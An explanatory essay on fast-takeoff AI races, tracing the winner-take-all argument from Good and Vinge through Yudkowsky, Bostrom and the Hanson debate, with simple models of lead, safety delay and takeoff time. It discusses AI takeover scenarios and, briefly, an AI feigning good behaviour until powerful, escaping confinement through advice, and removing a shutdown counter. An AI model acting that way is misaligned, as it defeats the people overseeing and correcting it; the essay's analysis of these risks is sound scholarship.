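# Fast takeoff, winner-take-all, and the fear that any delay for safety would be fatal

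## The argument and what it assumes

Fast takeoff is a scenario in which an artificial intelligence (AI) of roughly human ability improves its own design and within days, or even minutes, becomes far more capable than any person or organisation. Some of the first writers to take the scenario seriously concluded that, if the change came that quickly, the first project to set it off would decide what happened afterwards, and a project that paused to make its AI safe could lose everything to one that did not.

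The underlying idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently clever machine could raise its own intelligence, and that each improvement would help it find the next, until it soon far surpassed any human. He called this the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) explained in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, existed to prevent such an explosion from causing a catastrophe.

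Much of the vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, and from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A seed AI starts below or near human level and is meant to improve its own design. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days; older texts call this a "hard takeoff" or "foom". In a gradual takeoff, which many writers call "slow" or "soft", weaker systems change the world before the strongest ones arrive. Those labels are slightly misleading, because a gradual takeoff can still be over in a few years.

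### Four premises

Few writers set the argument out in full. A careful reader would probably reconstruct it like this:

1. A seed AI, once it can improve itself, does so very quickly.
2. The first project whose AI does this gains a decisive strategic advantage over everybody else.
3. Making such an AI safe takes extra time.
4. Some rival will not spend that time, and will build something unsafe.

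The conclusion is that a project that stops for safety lets an unsafe AI take control of the future. People often accept or reject the argument as a whole, though each premise is a separate claim with its own evidence.

The argument for a fast takeoff is that better AI does better AI research, which produces still better AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged an opposing pressure, since an AI will tend to make the easiest improvements first and find the remaining ones harder. They admitted that the rate of improvement is hard to estimate, but gave reasons to expect a high one. If software is the bottleneck, there may be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of the right program by the time somebody writes it. Humans are also unlikely to be near any upper limit on intelligence, since they are only the first species clever enough to produce a technological civilisation. These considerations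 make a fast takeoff possible but don't establish how long it would take. Yudkowsky and colleagues concluded that AI might reach superintelligence faster than researchers and policymakers could develop adequate safety measures, which might also be true of a takeoff lasting a year or two.

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other means large enough for complete world domination. A project that fully used such an advantage could create a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. If several projects or AI systems keep comparable power, the outcome is multipolar. Whether a lead is decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

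Researchers disagree about whether this advantage requires a fast takeoff. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, came close to saying that it does in the comments on Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disagreed. He argued that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. If AI brings change at ten to a hundred times that pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. He put the chance of a single project or AI getting into that position at 30 per cent or more, but described his case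 as an argument by analogy. He later found a serious flaw in it, discussed below, concerning how leads behave over time.

The premise that safety takes extra time sounds the most like common sense. The early literature aimed at Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI that reliably benefits humans however capable it becomes. He had set out designs for it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Later writers use the broader terms "safety tax" and "alignment tax" for the extra time or money a safe system needs, or the performance it gives up, compared with an unsafe one. The argument about races depends only on the extra time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) explained that alignment involves extra code, extra testing, and "not being able to do everything the fastest way". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the range of human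 abilities.) He claimed that, with the same ideas and similar computing power, a responsible project would take longer than one that cut every corner, by at least 50 per cent or two years, whichever is less. He had no AGI projects to measure, so he relied on comparisons with space probes, secure operating systems and surgery.

Some people at the Singularity Institute doubted that safety would slow them down. Fox and Sotala (2013), in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, reported hearing from people there that work on Friendliness would settle basic design questions that other builders were getting wrong, so the safe design might be finished first. Fox and Sotala disagreed, because they thought a team free to use messy, imperfect techniques would beat one that insisted on a proof of safety. They wanted effort to also go into imperfect safety measures for imperfect machines. To illustrate,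 they compared a 10 per cent chance of achieving complete safety with a 40 per cent chance of achieving a method that is 40 per cent safe, which multiply out to 10 per cent and 16 per cent respectively.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the 40 per cent was an illusion. A self-improving AI might rewrite itself a billion times, and if each rewrite carried its own independent chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the risk would accumulate. (At one in a million per rewrite, the probability of getting through a billion rewrites intact is effectively zero.) This disagreement matters for races because it bears on whether builders can choose how long to delay. If partial safety has value, a project can do as much safety work as its lead allows, but if it has none, the project has to delay until it has a full solution, which may take longer than its lead.

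The argument requires only one reckless rival. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an arms race might go to the competitor "most willing to trade off safety measures for speed". An international race could also aggravate risk-taking, hostile motives and errors of judgment, according to the essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises an objection from Scott Alexander that criticism of AI companies mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful ones, so that the reckless get there first.

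The argument also assumes that a hurried project would be unsafe. Yudkowsky and colleagues reasoned that an AI with almost any goal could, without malice, find other uses for the energy and materials humans need to survive. Such an AI might also behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, so its builders might not know it was dangerous. This explains how a careless project could cause a disaster unintentionally, but it does not show that every project that saves time on safety will cause one. A less cautious rival may still be cautious enough to avoid disaster.

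### When a delay decides the outcome

Even if we grant all four premises, whether a particular delay is fatal depends on three lengths of time: the careful project's lead over its nearest rival (L), its safety delay (D), and the time from the start of a takeoff to a position that nobody else can overturn (T).

Count from the day on which the careful project could have begun its takeoff had it skipped the safety work. The rival is ready after L, and the careful project after D. If D is shorter than L, the careful project still starts first, with L − D of its lead in hand. If D is longer than L, the rival starts first, by D − L. But the rival has settled the matter before the careful project starts only if its takeoff fits inside that gap:

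T < D − L, or equivalently D > L + T.

Suppose, for illustration, the lead is six months and the safety work takes nine. The rival then starts three months ahead of the careful project. If T is one week, roughly the scale Yudkowsky had in mind in his early texts, the rival has been unassailable for about twelve weeks by the time the careful project begins, so nothing the careful project does can change the outcome.

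Now let T be 24 months. When the careful project begins, the rival is an eighth of the way through its takeoff and has 21 months to go. At equal speed, the careful project would arrive three months after the rival, so it could still lose. But during those 21 months it could catch up, copy the rival's methods, or join others in holding the rival back. The rival could shut it out before it started only if the safety work took more than 30 months.

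Starting first doesn't guarantee winning either. With a delay of four months instead of nine, the careful project would start two months ahead. It would win outright if T were a week, but if T were 24 months, the rival would begin its own takeoff while either project could still win.

A fast takeoff brings T close to zero, so the condition becomes D > L. A delay is then fatal only when it is longer than the lead. A project that knows it is six months ahead can spend five months on safety and still start first.

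The fear that any delay would be fatal also assumes that the lead is either close to zero or unknown. If it is close to zero, even a short pause lets the rival start first. If it is unknown, a short pause only adds a risk of that. Suppose the lead is equally likely to be anything between zero and twelve months, and takeoff is instantaneous. A one-month pause then has a one-in-twelve chance of losing the race, and a six-month pause has an even chance. Those are serious risks when the stakes are this high, but builders can weigh them against the danger that the pause removes. An unknown lead therefore supports the claim that any delay could be fatal, but not the much stronger claim that any delay would be.

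A lead can also shrink before takeoff begins. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo explained that his own argument had confused a lead in ideas, meaning how many discoveries one project has that the next does not, with a lead in clock time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If nine-tenths of the first car's acceleration instead comes from a wind blowing on both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind stands for public research, which helps everybody. A leader that makes only a small part of the field's discoveries will gradually lose its lead in months as general progress speeds up. L in the condition above is the lead in clock time when takeoff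 begins, so a comfortable margin measured some years earlier may be gone by then.

T also needs care, because a frightening weapon does not necessarily put its owner beyond challenge. In Grace's reading group, one participant suggested the American atomic monopoly of 1945 as a possible decisive strategic advantage. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Neither could prove their case, but if the second participant was right, T would have lasted well past the first bomb.

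### Three meanings of "fatal"

Writers who call a delay fatal do not always mean the same thing. In the mildest sense, they mean that the project loses to another team and its investors lose their money. Second place is worth little or nothing in a winner-take-all contest, but such contests also occur in ordinary business, without self-improving machines.

In another sense, the builders or their country lose their influence over the future. This happens only if the winner has a decisive strategic advantage and uses it. Kokotajlo stresses that a project with such an advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail. The winner's AI need not be unsafe, since it could do exactly what its owners want. This sense is the closest to governments' concerns. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that destabilising AI developments could rupture the balance of power and make war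 between great powers more likely.

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander is not very worried about who wins the AI race, as long as the AI remains aligned, meaning that it keeps to the aims its builders intended. He argues that rulers put people in camps because they fear revolt, and that nobody can revolt against someone who controls a superintelligence. This argument seems hasty, because fear of revolt is only one of several motives for cruelty, and a ruler whom nobody can remove has no need to listen to anyone.

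In the gravest sense of "fatal", humanity dies because the winner's AI is unsafe. The danger comes entirely from the rival's carelessness, so it hardly matters which country or company built the AI. The AI also would not need to dominate the world, since it could destroy itself along with civilisation, and the EA Forum entry notes that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction. The relevant T is therefore the time until the rival's AI can do irreparable harm, which could be shorter than the time until its position is unassailable.

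What a project should do depends on which of these outcomes it fears. If it fears losing influence, skipping the safety work is at least a coherent response, because the project reaches the start sooner. If it fears extinction, skipping the work helps only to the extent that its own rushed AI is less likely to be deadly than the rival's. If safety really does take the extra time, a careful project that skips the work also builds an unsafe AI, only sooner than its rival. It would do better to shorten D by solving the safety problems in advance, or to persuade the rival to slow down. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues recommended both approaches, calling for early research on AI that keeps stable goals while it modifies itself and for better methods of international cooperation to avoid an arms race.

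## How finishing first came to seem decisive, 1965–2008

The people who first described an intelligence explosion said little about races. Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that humanity's survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His hurry did not come from fear of a competitor. He expected the machine to be the last invention people would ever need to make, and thought it more likely than not that somebody would build it before the end of the twentieth century.

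Good put no figure on the speed of the explosion, but he came closest in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He imagined teaching a machine how it was made and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one. Science would then develop explosively, which he explained in a note as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He expected medicine and other pressing fields to advance greatly each month, perhaps with human scientists reduced to a supporting role. He guessed this would happen in 1978. Most people would call this a fast takeoff, though it would still have been slow enough for people to read the results.

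Good was hopeful about control, but in 1965 he added a condition to his remark about the last invention, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In 1962 he had wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed that the two machines would hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to merge. He called this a possible route to world government. He was probably half joking, but he was already imagining a single machine in charge of the world, formed by a merger. He saw an opportunity in two superpowers finishing at about the same time, a prospect that later writers found frightening.

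Other writers of the 1960s were less relaxed. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, Muehlhauser (2012) traced the competitive version of the argument to two works of 1966. In the novel *Colossus*, the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one of them takes control of the planet. The other work, by a writer named Cade, made the same case as a forecast. Cade argued that a government would get worse advice from its machine if it restricted what the machine could know, but would in effect hand over the country if it restricted nothing. Somebody was still bound to build such a machine, because any major nation led by a superior intelligence would quickly dominate the world. Every other nation would then have to surrender control to its own machine or submit to a foreign one.

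Cade's argument already includes a winner-take-all contest and a safety tax, since the restrictions that keep a machine under control also make it less useful. It does not include a fast takeoff, because his machine wins by giving better political and economic advice, which would presumably take years to make a difference. The belief that the leader takes everything is therefore older than the belief that it does so within days, and someone could hold the first belief without expecting a sudden jump.

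*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made the sudden jump central to the story of superhuman intelligence. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented the paper at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He described the change that would follow as an exponential runaway, possibly "in the blink of an eye", and suggested that the trigger would probably surprise even the researchers involved. He admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two later, or even a day or two later, the best being the rise of humankind among the animals.

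Vinge thought nobody would control the result. In his view, Good had captured the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He did not expect confinement to work either, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to come up with helpful advice that incidentally set it free.

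Vinge's paper has no human winner, but he gave two reasons why restraint would fail, and later writers kept returning to them. The economic, military and even artistic advantages of every advance in automation are so large, he argued, that outlawing such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought that a machine bound by rules strict enough to make it safe would be clearly less capable than one without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous kind.

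That second reason concerns performance, so a careful project with a year's lead would still end up with the weaker machine. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Competition can favour one kind of machine over another only if both exist long enough for people to choose between them. If the first superhuman machine changes everything within a day or two, nobody gets to choose, and what matters is which machine somebody switched on first.

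### "Creating Friendly AI"

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky argued that the designers of a Friendly AI should assume a "hard takeoff" that reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours, even though a cautious forecaster would say months or years. He wanted them to be conservative in the way that engineers are. Someone making a conservative forecast of a toll bridge's income assumes that few drivers will use it, but the bridge's engineer assumes that ten times the expected number will, most of them in heavy trucks. Yudkowsky also thought that an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome.

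He inferred the AI's power from its speed. In his default scenario, a single seed AI becomes superintelligent and then develops nanotechnology, machinery that works at the scale of molecules, by the fastest route physics allows, which he thought was short. An AI that could work out how proteins fold could order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn it into proteins, which would serve as its first tools. The first AI to get this far would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". The protein-folding step looks weaker now, since DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of most catalogued proteins and no such nanotechnology has followed. But AlphaFold is not a superintelligence trying to build tools, so this weakens the claim that solving protein folding would be enough without refuting the rest of the argument.

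In this scenario the AI has the power, not the people who built it. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would do the right thing even where its programmers were mistaken about what that was, and he remarked that a superintelligent Friendly AI would not care how much money anybody owned. He therefore cared little which well-meaning project finished first, but a great deal whether the first AI was Friendly. Of the three meanings of "fatal" given earlier, the one he feared was extinction, and he hardly thought about one country or company losing its influence to another.

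His favoured account of what a Friendly AI would do with absolute power was the Sysop Scenario, named after the system operator who administers a computer network. The AI would become a kind of operating system for all the matter in human space. A person could not kill or harm another person without consent because the attempt would fail, just as a program on a well-run computer cannot write to another program's memory. Otherwise people could do as they liked. In one version, the AI would offer every living person a six-billionth share of the Solar System.

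Yudkowsky defended the scenario with what is probably the clearest early argument against a world of many AIs. He borrowed the setting of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives as software in separate communities called polises, and imagined each seed AI of the twenty-first century becoming the operating system of its own polis. Most of these AIs might be good, and some of the evil ones might keep to themselves. But sooner or later one would be both evil and aggressive, and it would swallow everybody not behind the impregnable defences of an existing superintelligence. There would be no new AIs after that. He compared the process to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears.

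The comparison assumes that each new AI independently has the same chance *p* of being an aggressor. The chance of getting through *n* of them safely is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, however small *p* is. If *p* is one in 52, the chance falls below a half at the 36th AI and to about 2 per cent at the 200th.

Yudkowsky conceded that the argument relied on attackers having the advantage over defenders, and that they might not. But he thought strong defences would create a worse problem. The rulers of an evil polis could create and torture trillions of minds, and nobody outside could break in to stop them. He concluded that a single underlying operating system was the likely answer whichever side had the advantage.

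The card-deck argument's weak point is its assumption that each AI is a separate draw from the deck. Existing AIs would see the danger too, and with their head start they could agree to inspect newcomers and act together against an aggressor. This might not work, but the argument doesn't rule it out. The argument gives a good reason to want somebody to police new AIs, but it doesn't show that the first AI must rule alone. Yudkowsky held the conclusion fairly loosely. He wrote that the AI, not its programmers, would make the choice, and that he would lose his reason for favouring the scenario if somebody showed that neither problem was real.

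### A small price for safety

Even with stakes this high, Yudkowsky was mostly unworried in 2001 that safety work would make a careful project lose its lead. He told designers not to give up on demanding safety assumptions too soon, because meeting them "may not cost as much as you expect". He predicted that a project that ignored Friendliness would not gain a huge advantage, since he expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI. On a two-year project with a fixed team, that is at most about ten weeks. By 2017, as the previous section described, he claimed that a two-year project would need at least another year for safety. He had no finished AI to measure either time, so the change reflects his growing respect for the problem more than new data about projects.

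He thought the minimum for companies was modest. A commercial project that seriously expected to go beyond human level should build each structural safety feature one step before the AI needed it. For the content of Friendliness, meaning what the AI would learn about right and wrong, it should do the 10 per cent of the work that gave 90 per cent of the benefit. Only a non-profit such as the Singularity Institute was free to pursue the remaining 10 per cent of the benefit, which would take nine times the effort.

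He made an exception for a world with very abundant computing power. He argued that the point at which a hard takeoff becomes possible depends on how much hardware the system has and how well it can rewrite its own code, not on how much it has learned about Friendliness. With enough hardware, a crude program might take off before anyone had taught it anything worth preserving, and a project that relied on brute force would then have an advantage over one that relied on understanding.

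On this view, delay has a drawback even for a project with no competitors. The longer AI takes to arrive, the more powerful computers will be when it does, so takeoff will be possible at a lower level of intelligence and will go faster once it begins.

Yudkowsky did plan for one deliberate pause, which he called a "controlled ascent". If an AI became capable of a hard takeoff before its Friendliness was ready, its programmers would ask it to hold off while they caught up. He described a simple version that any project could build, in which the program counts its own improvements. Suppose it normally makes 1,000 a day. If 50,000 accumulate without a programmer's approval, it stops trying to improve and calls the programmers. If the count still reaches 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down. The program has to check the counter after every improvement, because "a lot can happen in an hour".

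He acknowledged this device's limits. The counter would miss an AI whose improvements grew in quality rather than number, or one that became generally intelligent within the first 50,000 improvements. A more mature AI would notice that something kept switching it off and might well remove the obstacle, perhaps taking it for a bug, unless it understood and accepted the reason for the pause. The figures were only illustrations, since nobody had a self-improving system to test them on.

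A controlled ascent is a safety delay taken at the worst moment, when the AI is ready to proceed. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" throughout. He thought that a permanent delay was probably impossible to justify, and that the time available would depend partly on whether the public was likely to panic. If projects were competing, he thought the pause had to be short relative to the gaps between them. This is the previous section's condition for a very fast takeoff, in which a delay is fatal if it is longer than the project's lead.

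The length of the pause also depends on what the project did earlier. A company that had done only the recommended minimum would have much work left when the takeoff began, and Yudkowsky warned that a fast controlled ascent might then be impossible. Neglecting safety work in the early years therefore postpones much of the delay to the final weeks, when each day matters most.

*Creating Friendly AI* contained nearly the whole winner-take-all picture, but without much of the fear that usually goes with it. In its account, the first AI would decide the future, but making that AI safe would add only a little to the work of building it, so a careful project could expect to stay competitive.

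### The first-mover effect

Bostrom gave the same ideas a more academic form. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he suggested that the last step, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, might take days rather than years. A superintelligence might then be impossible to stop, so the outcome would depend on the motives it started with. He described two ways its makers could get those motives wrong. They might build it to serve only themselves, or they might mean well but mistakenly build a machine that cared only about manufacturing paperclips. Who finishes first matters if the danger is selfishness, but the risk of a mistake depends on how well the makers do the work.

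Bostrom also argued against waiting too long. If superintelligence is possible at all, he reasoned, people will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take that gamble at some point. In the meantime it faces other dangers that a superintelligence could help to remove, and advanced nanotechnology is one of the main ones. Again, his argument did not involve a rival AI. Yudkowsky had argued similarly in 2001 that success with AI would do more to reduce the danger from nanotechnology than success with nanotechnology would do to reduce the danger from AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec had gone further in 1988, as Muehlhauser records, and justified rushing towards intelligent machines by citing viruses, asteroids and the eventual expansion of the sun.

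These arguments are easy to confuse with the argument about races because both imply that delay is dangerous, but they differ in how much danger a short delay adds. A two-month pause can be fatal if a rival is six weeks behind. The expansion of the sun does not make such a short pause fatal, and even a serious yearly risk from some other technology adds only a little danger for each month of waiting. A person who fully accepted Bostrom's case could still favour a delay of several years if it greatly improved the odds of getting the machine's motives right.

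In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom described a singleton as able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory. It could be a machine, but also a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or a set of global norms with effective enforcement. Good's merged oracle and Yudkowsky's Sysop are singletons, and so is the alliance of watchful AIs that might answer the card-deck argument.

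Bostrom hypothesized that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form some kind of singleton. This would be true even if the world's governments gradually merged over three centuries, in which case no project would have needed to hurry. The hypothesis gives a reason to race only if one also assumes that the singleton will form quickly and that whoever has the first powerful AI will form it.

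Yudkowsky made that addition explicit in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. He called it the first-mover effect, meaning that the outcome for life on Earth would depend mainly on the character of whichever mind first crossed some key threshold of intelligence. This requires that the first AI over the threshold be able to wipe out humanity if it is hostile or indifferent, and to stop a later, hostile AI from doing so if it is Friendly.

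He sketched several ways this could happen, with leads of very different sizes. In the case closest to his earlier work, an AI begins to improve itself and reaches superintelligence within weeks, while projects are so thinly spread that no other crosses the threshold in time. In another, the first AI takes over the internet and keeps its rivals out. In the case with the smallest lead, two AIs are almost equally advanced. One solves protein folding three days before the other and has working nanotechnology six hours before, which is long enough to disable its rival.

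In the last case, it is almost literally true that any delay would be fatal. If six hours decide the future, a project can lose by stopping work overnight. But six hours are decisive only if the leading AI can find and disable its rival in that time, and if the rival, which is nearly as capable and three days from solving the same problem, cannot hide, copy itself or strike first. That would be a remarkable coincidence of abilities. In the thinly spread case, a project might be able to pause for months without being overtaken. Yudkowsky's chapter therefore supports very different attitudes to delay, depending on how many serious projects there are and how close together they are.

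The effect also mattered for what people could do about the danger. Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Some need everyone, and he considered these unworkable because a single defector can ruin them. Majoritarian strategies need most voters, legislators or countries, and can succeed if there are decades in which to build support. Local strategies need only enough concentrated talent, will and money for one task. If the first AI determines the outcome, then building a Friendly one first is a local strategy, since one good team can protect everyone else. Otherwise, one Friendly AI is not enough, and most of the world's AIs may need to be safe, which is a majoritarian problem at best.

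The first-mover effect gave a very small organisation a way to save the world. This is a reason to be a little wary of the premise, because people tend to be generous towards premises that make their own work important, but it doesn't show that the premise is false. The effect also gives every other small team the same opportunity, including the careless ones. Someone who found it encouraging in 2001, when making AI safe seemed to need little extra work, therefore had reason to find it alarming once safety seemed to need much more.

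### "Beat you to the punch"

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a blog post, Yudkowsky (2008) dated a change in his thinking about AI risk to late 2002, about eighteen months after *Creating Friendly AI*. He had looked back at the AI designs he proposed in 1997 and asked what they would have done. He concluded that, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed everyone, including him. He had known that he might make a fundamental mistake and had argued carefully for tolerating that risk, but it had never seemed real to him.

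The post also reports that when he raised Friendly AI with other researchers, some replied that if he delayed development to work on safety, projects that did not care about it "will beat you to the punch". He admitted that he used to say such things himself. He now suspected that people who said them could vividly imagine a headline announcing somebody else's success, but could not imagine their own mistake killing six billion people. They also had professional reasons not to stop, since a researcher who said "I'm not ready to write code" lost standing at once, while one who claimed to need only funding might keep some credit.

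The psychological diagnosis may well be right about some researchers, but it doesn't show that their objection is wrong. A person can fear both their own mistakes and a rival's, and the objection would be just as strong if a calm person made it.

Yudkowsky gives a better answer in the post, which is that a project can be the best of the available candidates, follow every rule its field has taught it, and still build something that kills everyone. He compared the situation to stepping on ground that may hide a landmine. If there is one, it will go off no matter how good the arguments were for taking the step. He decided that the only policy that would have saved his younger self was to refuse to proceed "until I know positively that the ground is safe".

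This refutes a lazy form of the racing argument, in which a team reasons that it should hurry because it is more responsible than its competitors. A team can be more responsible than its competitors and still not be nearly responsible enough. But this does not show what a careful team should do if someone else is about to cause a catastrophe for everyone.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, pressed that point in the comments. He understood Yudkowsky's plan as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AI. Legg thought this was risky because anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a project that insisted on this order was unlikely to finish first.

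Several readers answered him. One argued that arriving faster was pointless unless the plan led somewhere good, because a project that left out Friendliness would be working towards destruction. Another thought that the two efforts might be combined, with one team finishing its theory of Friendliness at about the time that another finished its AI. That would help only if the second team was willing to wait and the theory applied to its machine. The same reader also wondered how to steer the whole field towards research compatible with Friendliness. A third held that a sufficiently robust solution would amount to a working AI, so the order would hardly matter.

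Legg and his critics were really disagreeing about a few probabilities, and it helps to put numbers on them. Suppose that a project is certain to finish first if it rushes. Its rushed AI has a 30 per cent chance of being safe, the rival's has 5 per cent, and the project's careful AI would have 80 per cent. If the project takes its time, it finishes first with probability *q*, and otherwise the rival's AI decides the matter. The chance of a safe outcome is then

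0.80*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*),

which is better than 30 per cent when *q* is more than one third. A project that expects its delay to leave it a one-in-five chance of finishing first should rush, on these figures, and Legg would be right.

Now suppose that the rushed AI has only a 5 per cent chance of being safe, the same as the rival's. Taking the time is then better as long as *q*, the chance of winning while doing so, is above zero. This is roughly what Yudkowsky believed after 2002. He thought that the target for a safe AI was very small, and that a hurried project would miss it almost as surely as a careless one. If Legg was right that the careful project would almost never win, caution would help very little, but it would do no harm. The dispute therefore depended on how much safety a project could achieve in a hurry, which neither man could measure in 2008.

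The speed of takeoff affects this calculation in two opposing ways. A fast takeoff makes delay riskier, because a project that starts late finds that its rival has already won, which lowers *q*. It also removes any second chance after a careless launch, which lowers the odds that a rushed AI turns out safe. Yudkowsky described this second effect in 2001. He noted that on the slow view of takeoff, somebody can always pull the plug on the first version if it goes wrong, while on the fast view, the first version must contain no error from which its builders cannot recover.

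Suppose, using the earlier figures, that a project launches an AI with a flaw that becomes visible after three months. If takeoff lasts 24 months, the builders have 21 months to repair the flaw, and outsiders have time to help them or force them to stop. If takeoff lasts a week, the flaw becomes visible about twelve weeks after takeoff has ended. A fast takeoff removes the time a slower rival would need to catch up, which is also the time the leader would need to correct its mistakes. The argument that a fast takeoff leaves no time to pause therefore also implies that the launch has to be right the first time.

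In his 2001 text Yudkowsky had illustrated this with Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised and improved its own problem-solving rules. Nobody had run a system of that kind before Lenat switched it on. Yudkowsky thought the chance of a hard takeoff had been tiny, but he pointed out that if one had been possible, nothing else would have prevented it. Manhattan Project physicists had at least taken seriously the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and a paper eventually presented calculations to show that it could not. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had done anything comparable for Eurisko.

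One reader in the comments doubted that the contest would have a single winner, objecting that the world was unlikely to fit a "binary" model in which a project either wins or loses.

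## Why one project was expected to leap ahead, and the objections, 2008–2013

The economist Robin Hanson shared that reader's doubt and developed it much more fully. In November and December 2008, he and Yudkowsky argued in dozens of blog posts about whether one AI could outpace the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some later material.

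Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would have an almost unprecedented impact, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson guessed that it would come first as emulations, software copies of scanned human brains, while Yudkowsky expected programmers to write it directly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-written AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put this chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

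Hanson also expected rapid change. He saw history as long periods of steady growth, with animal brains, humans, farming and industry each starting a period of faster growth. If the pattern continued, the next transition would take a few years at most and leave the world economy doubling every week to month. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to the "fast" part of his scenario, whereas Hanson objected to the "local" part, the claim that the gains would happen inside one project and stay there. Their debate was therefore mostly about whether the first project would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

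### Improvements that produce more improvements

Yudkowsky began his case with the sources of improvement. A programmer who writes a chess program uses what she knows about chess, methods for solving programming problems, and a brain that evolution designed. Knowledge helps people find more knowledge, and methods such as science help them find it faster. But people had never used either to change the basic workings of their own brains.

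Suppose somebody asks an AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI uses such an algorithm itself, so it can install the new version and work on its next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky called this recursive self-improvement, and he rejected the claim that humanity had been doing the same thing since the invention of farming.

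He compared the difference to reinvesting interest. If the owner of a bond spends the payments, the total received grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the owner buys more bonds with them, the rate of growth is proportional to what has already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially. Over thirty years at 10 per cent a year, a $100 bond brings its owner $400 in the first case, including the original $100, and about $1,745 in the second.

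Yudkowsky did not think that such equations could describe a real self-improving AI, whose progress he expected to be much more uneven. It might also stop almost at once. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can rewrite itself, gain perhaps 50 per cent in speed and never improve again. Eurisko improved some of its own rules and then stopped making progress. But Yudkowsky thought that an AI would either stall like this or improve explosively. He thought a gradual takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and he called this narrow possibility the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

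The gap may be much wider than he thought. Suppose an AI improves at a rate proportional to its ability raised to a power *a*. If *a* is greater than one, its ability becomes infinite in finite time. If *a* is exactly one, growth is exponential. If *a* is between zero and one, the AI keeps improving without stalling or exploding. For example, when *a* is one half, its ability grows roughly with the square of time. Even exponential growth can be slow, since the doubling time could be a decade rather than a week.

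He thought that evolution was evidence against strongly diminishing returns. Natural selection searches blindly, yet it did not need ten times as long for each further step towards human intelligence. Human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size. If blind search had not met a barrier before reaching human intelligence, he saw little reason why an intelligent designer should meet one at about that level. He conceded that insightful design might run into diminishing returns where evolution had not. Also, only a species that had become intelligent could ask how hard it was, so our ancestors' progress may have been unusually lucky.

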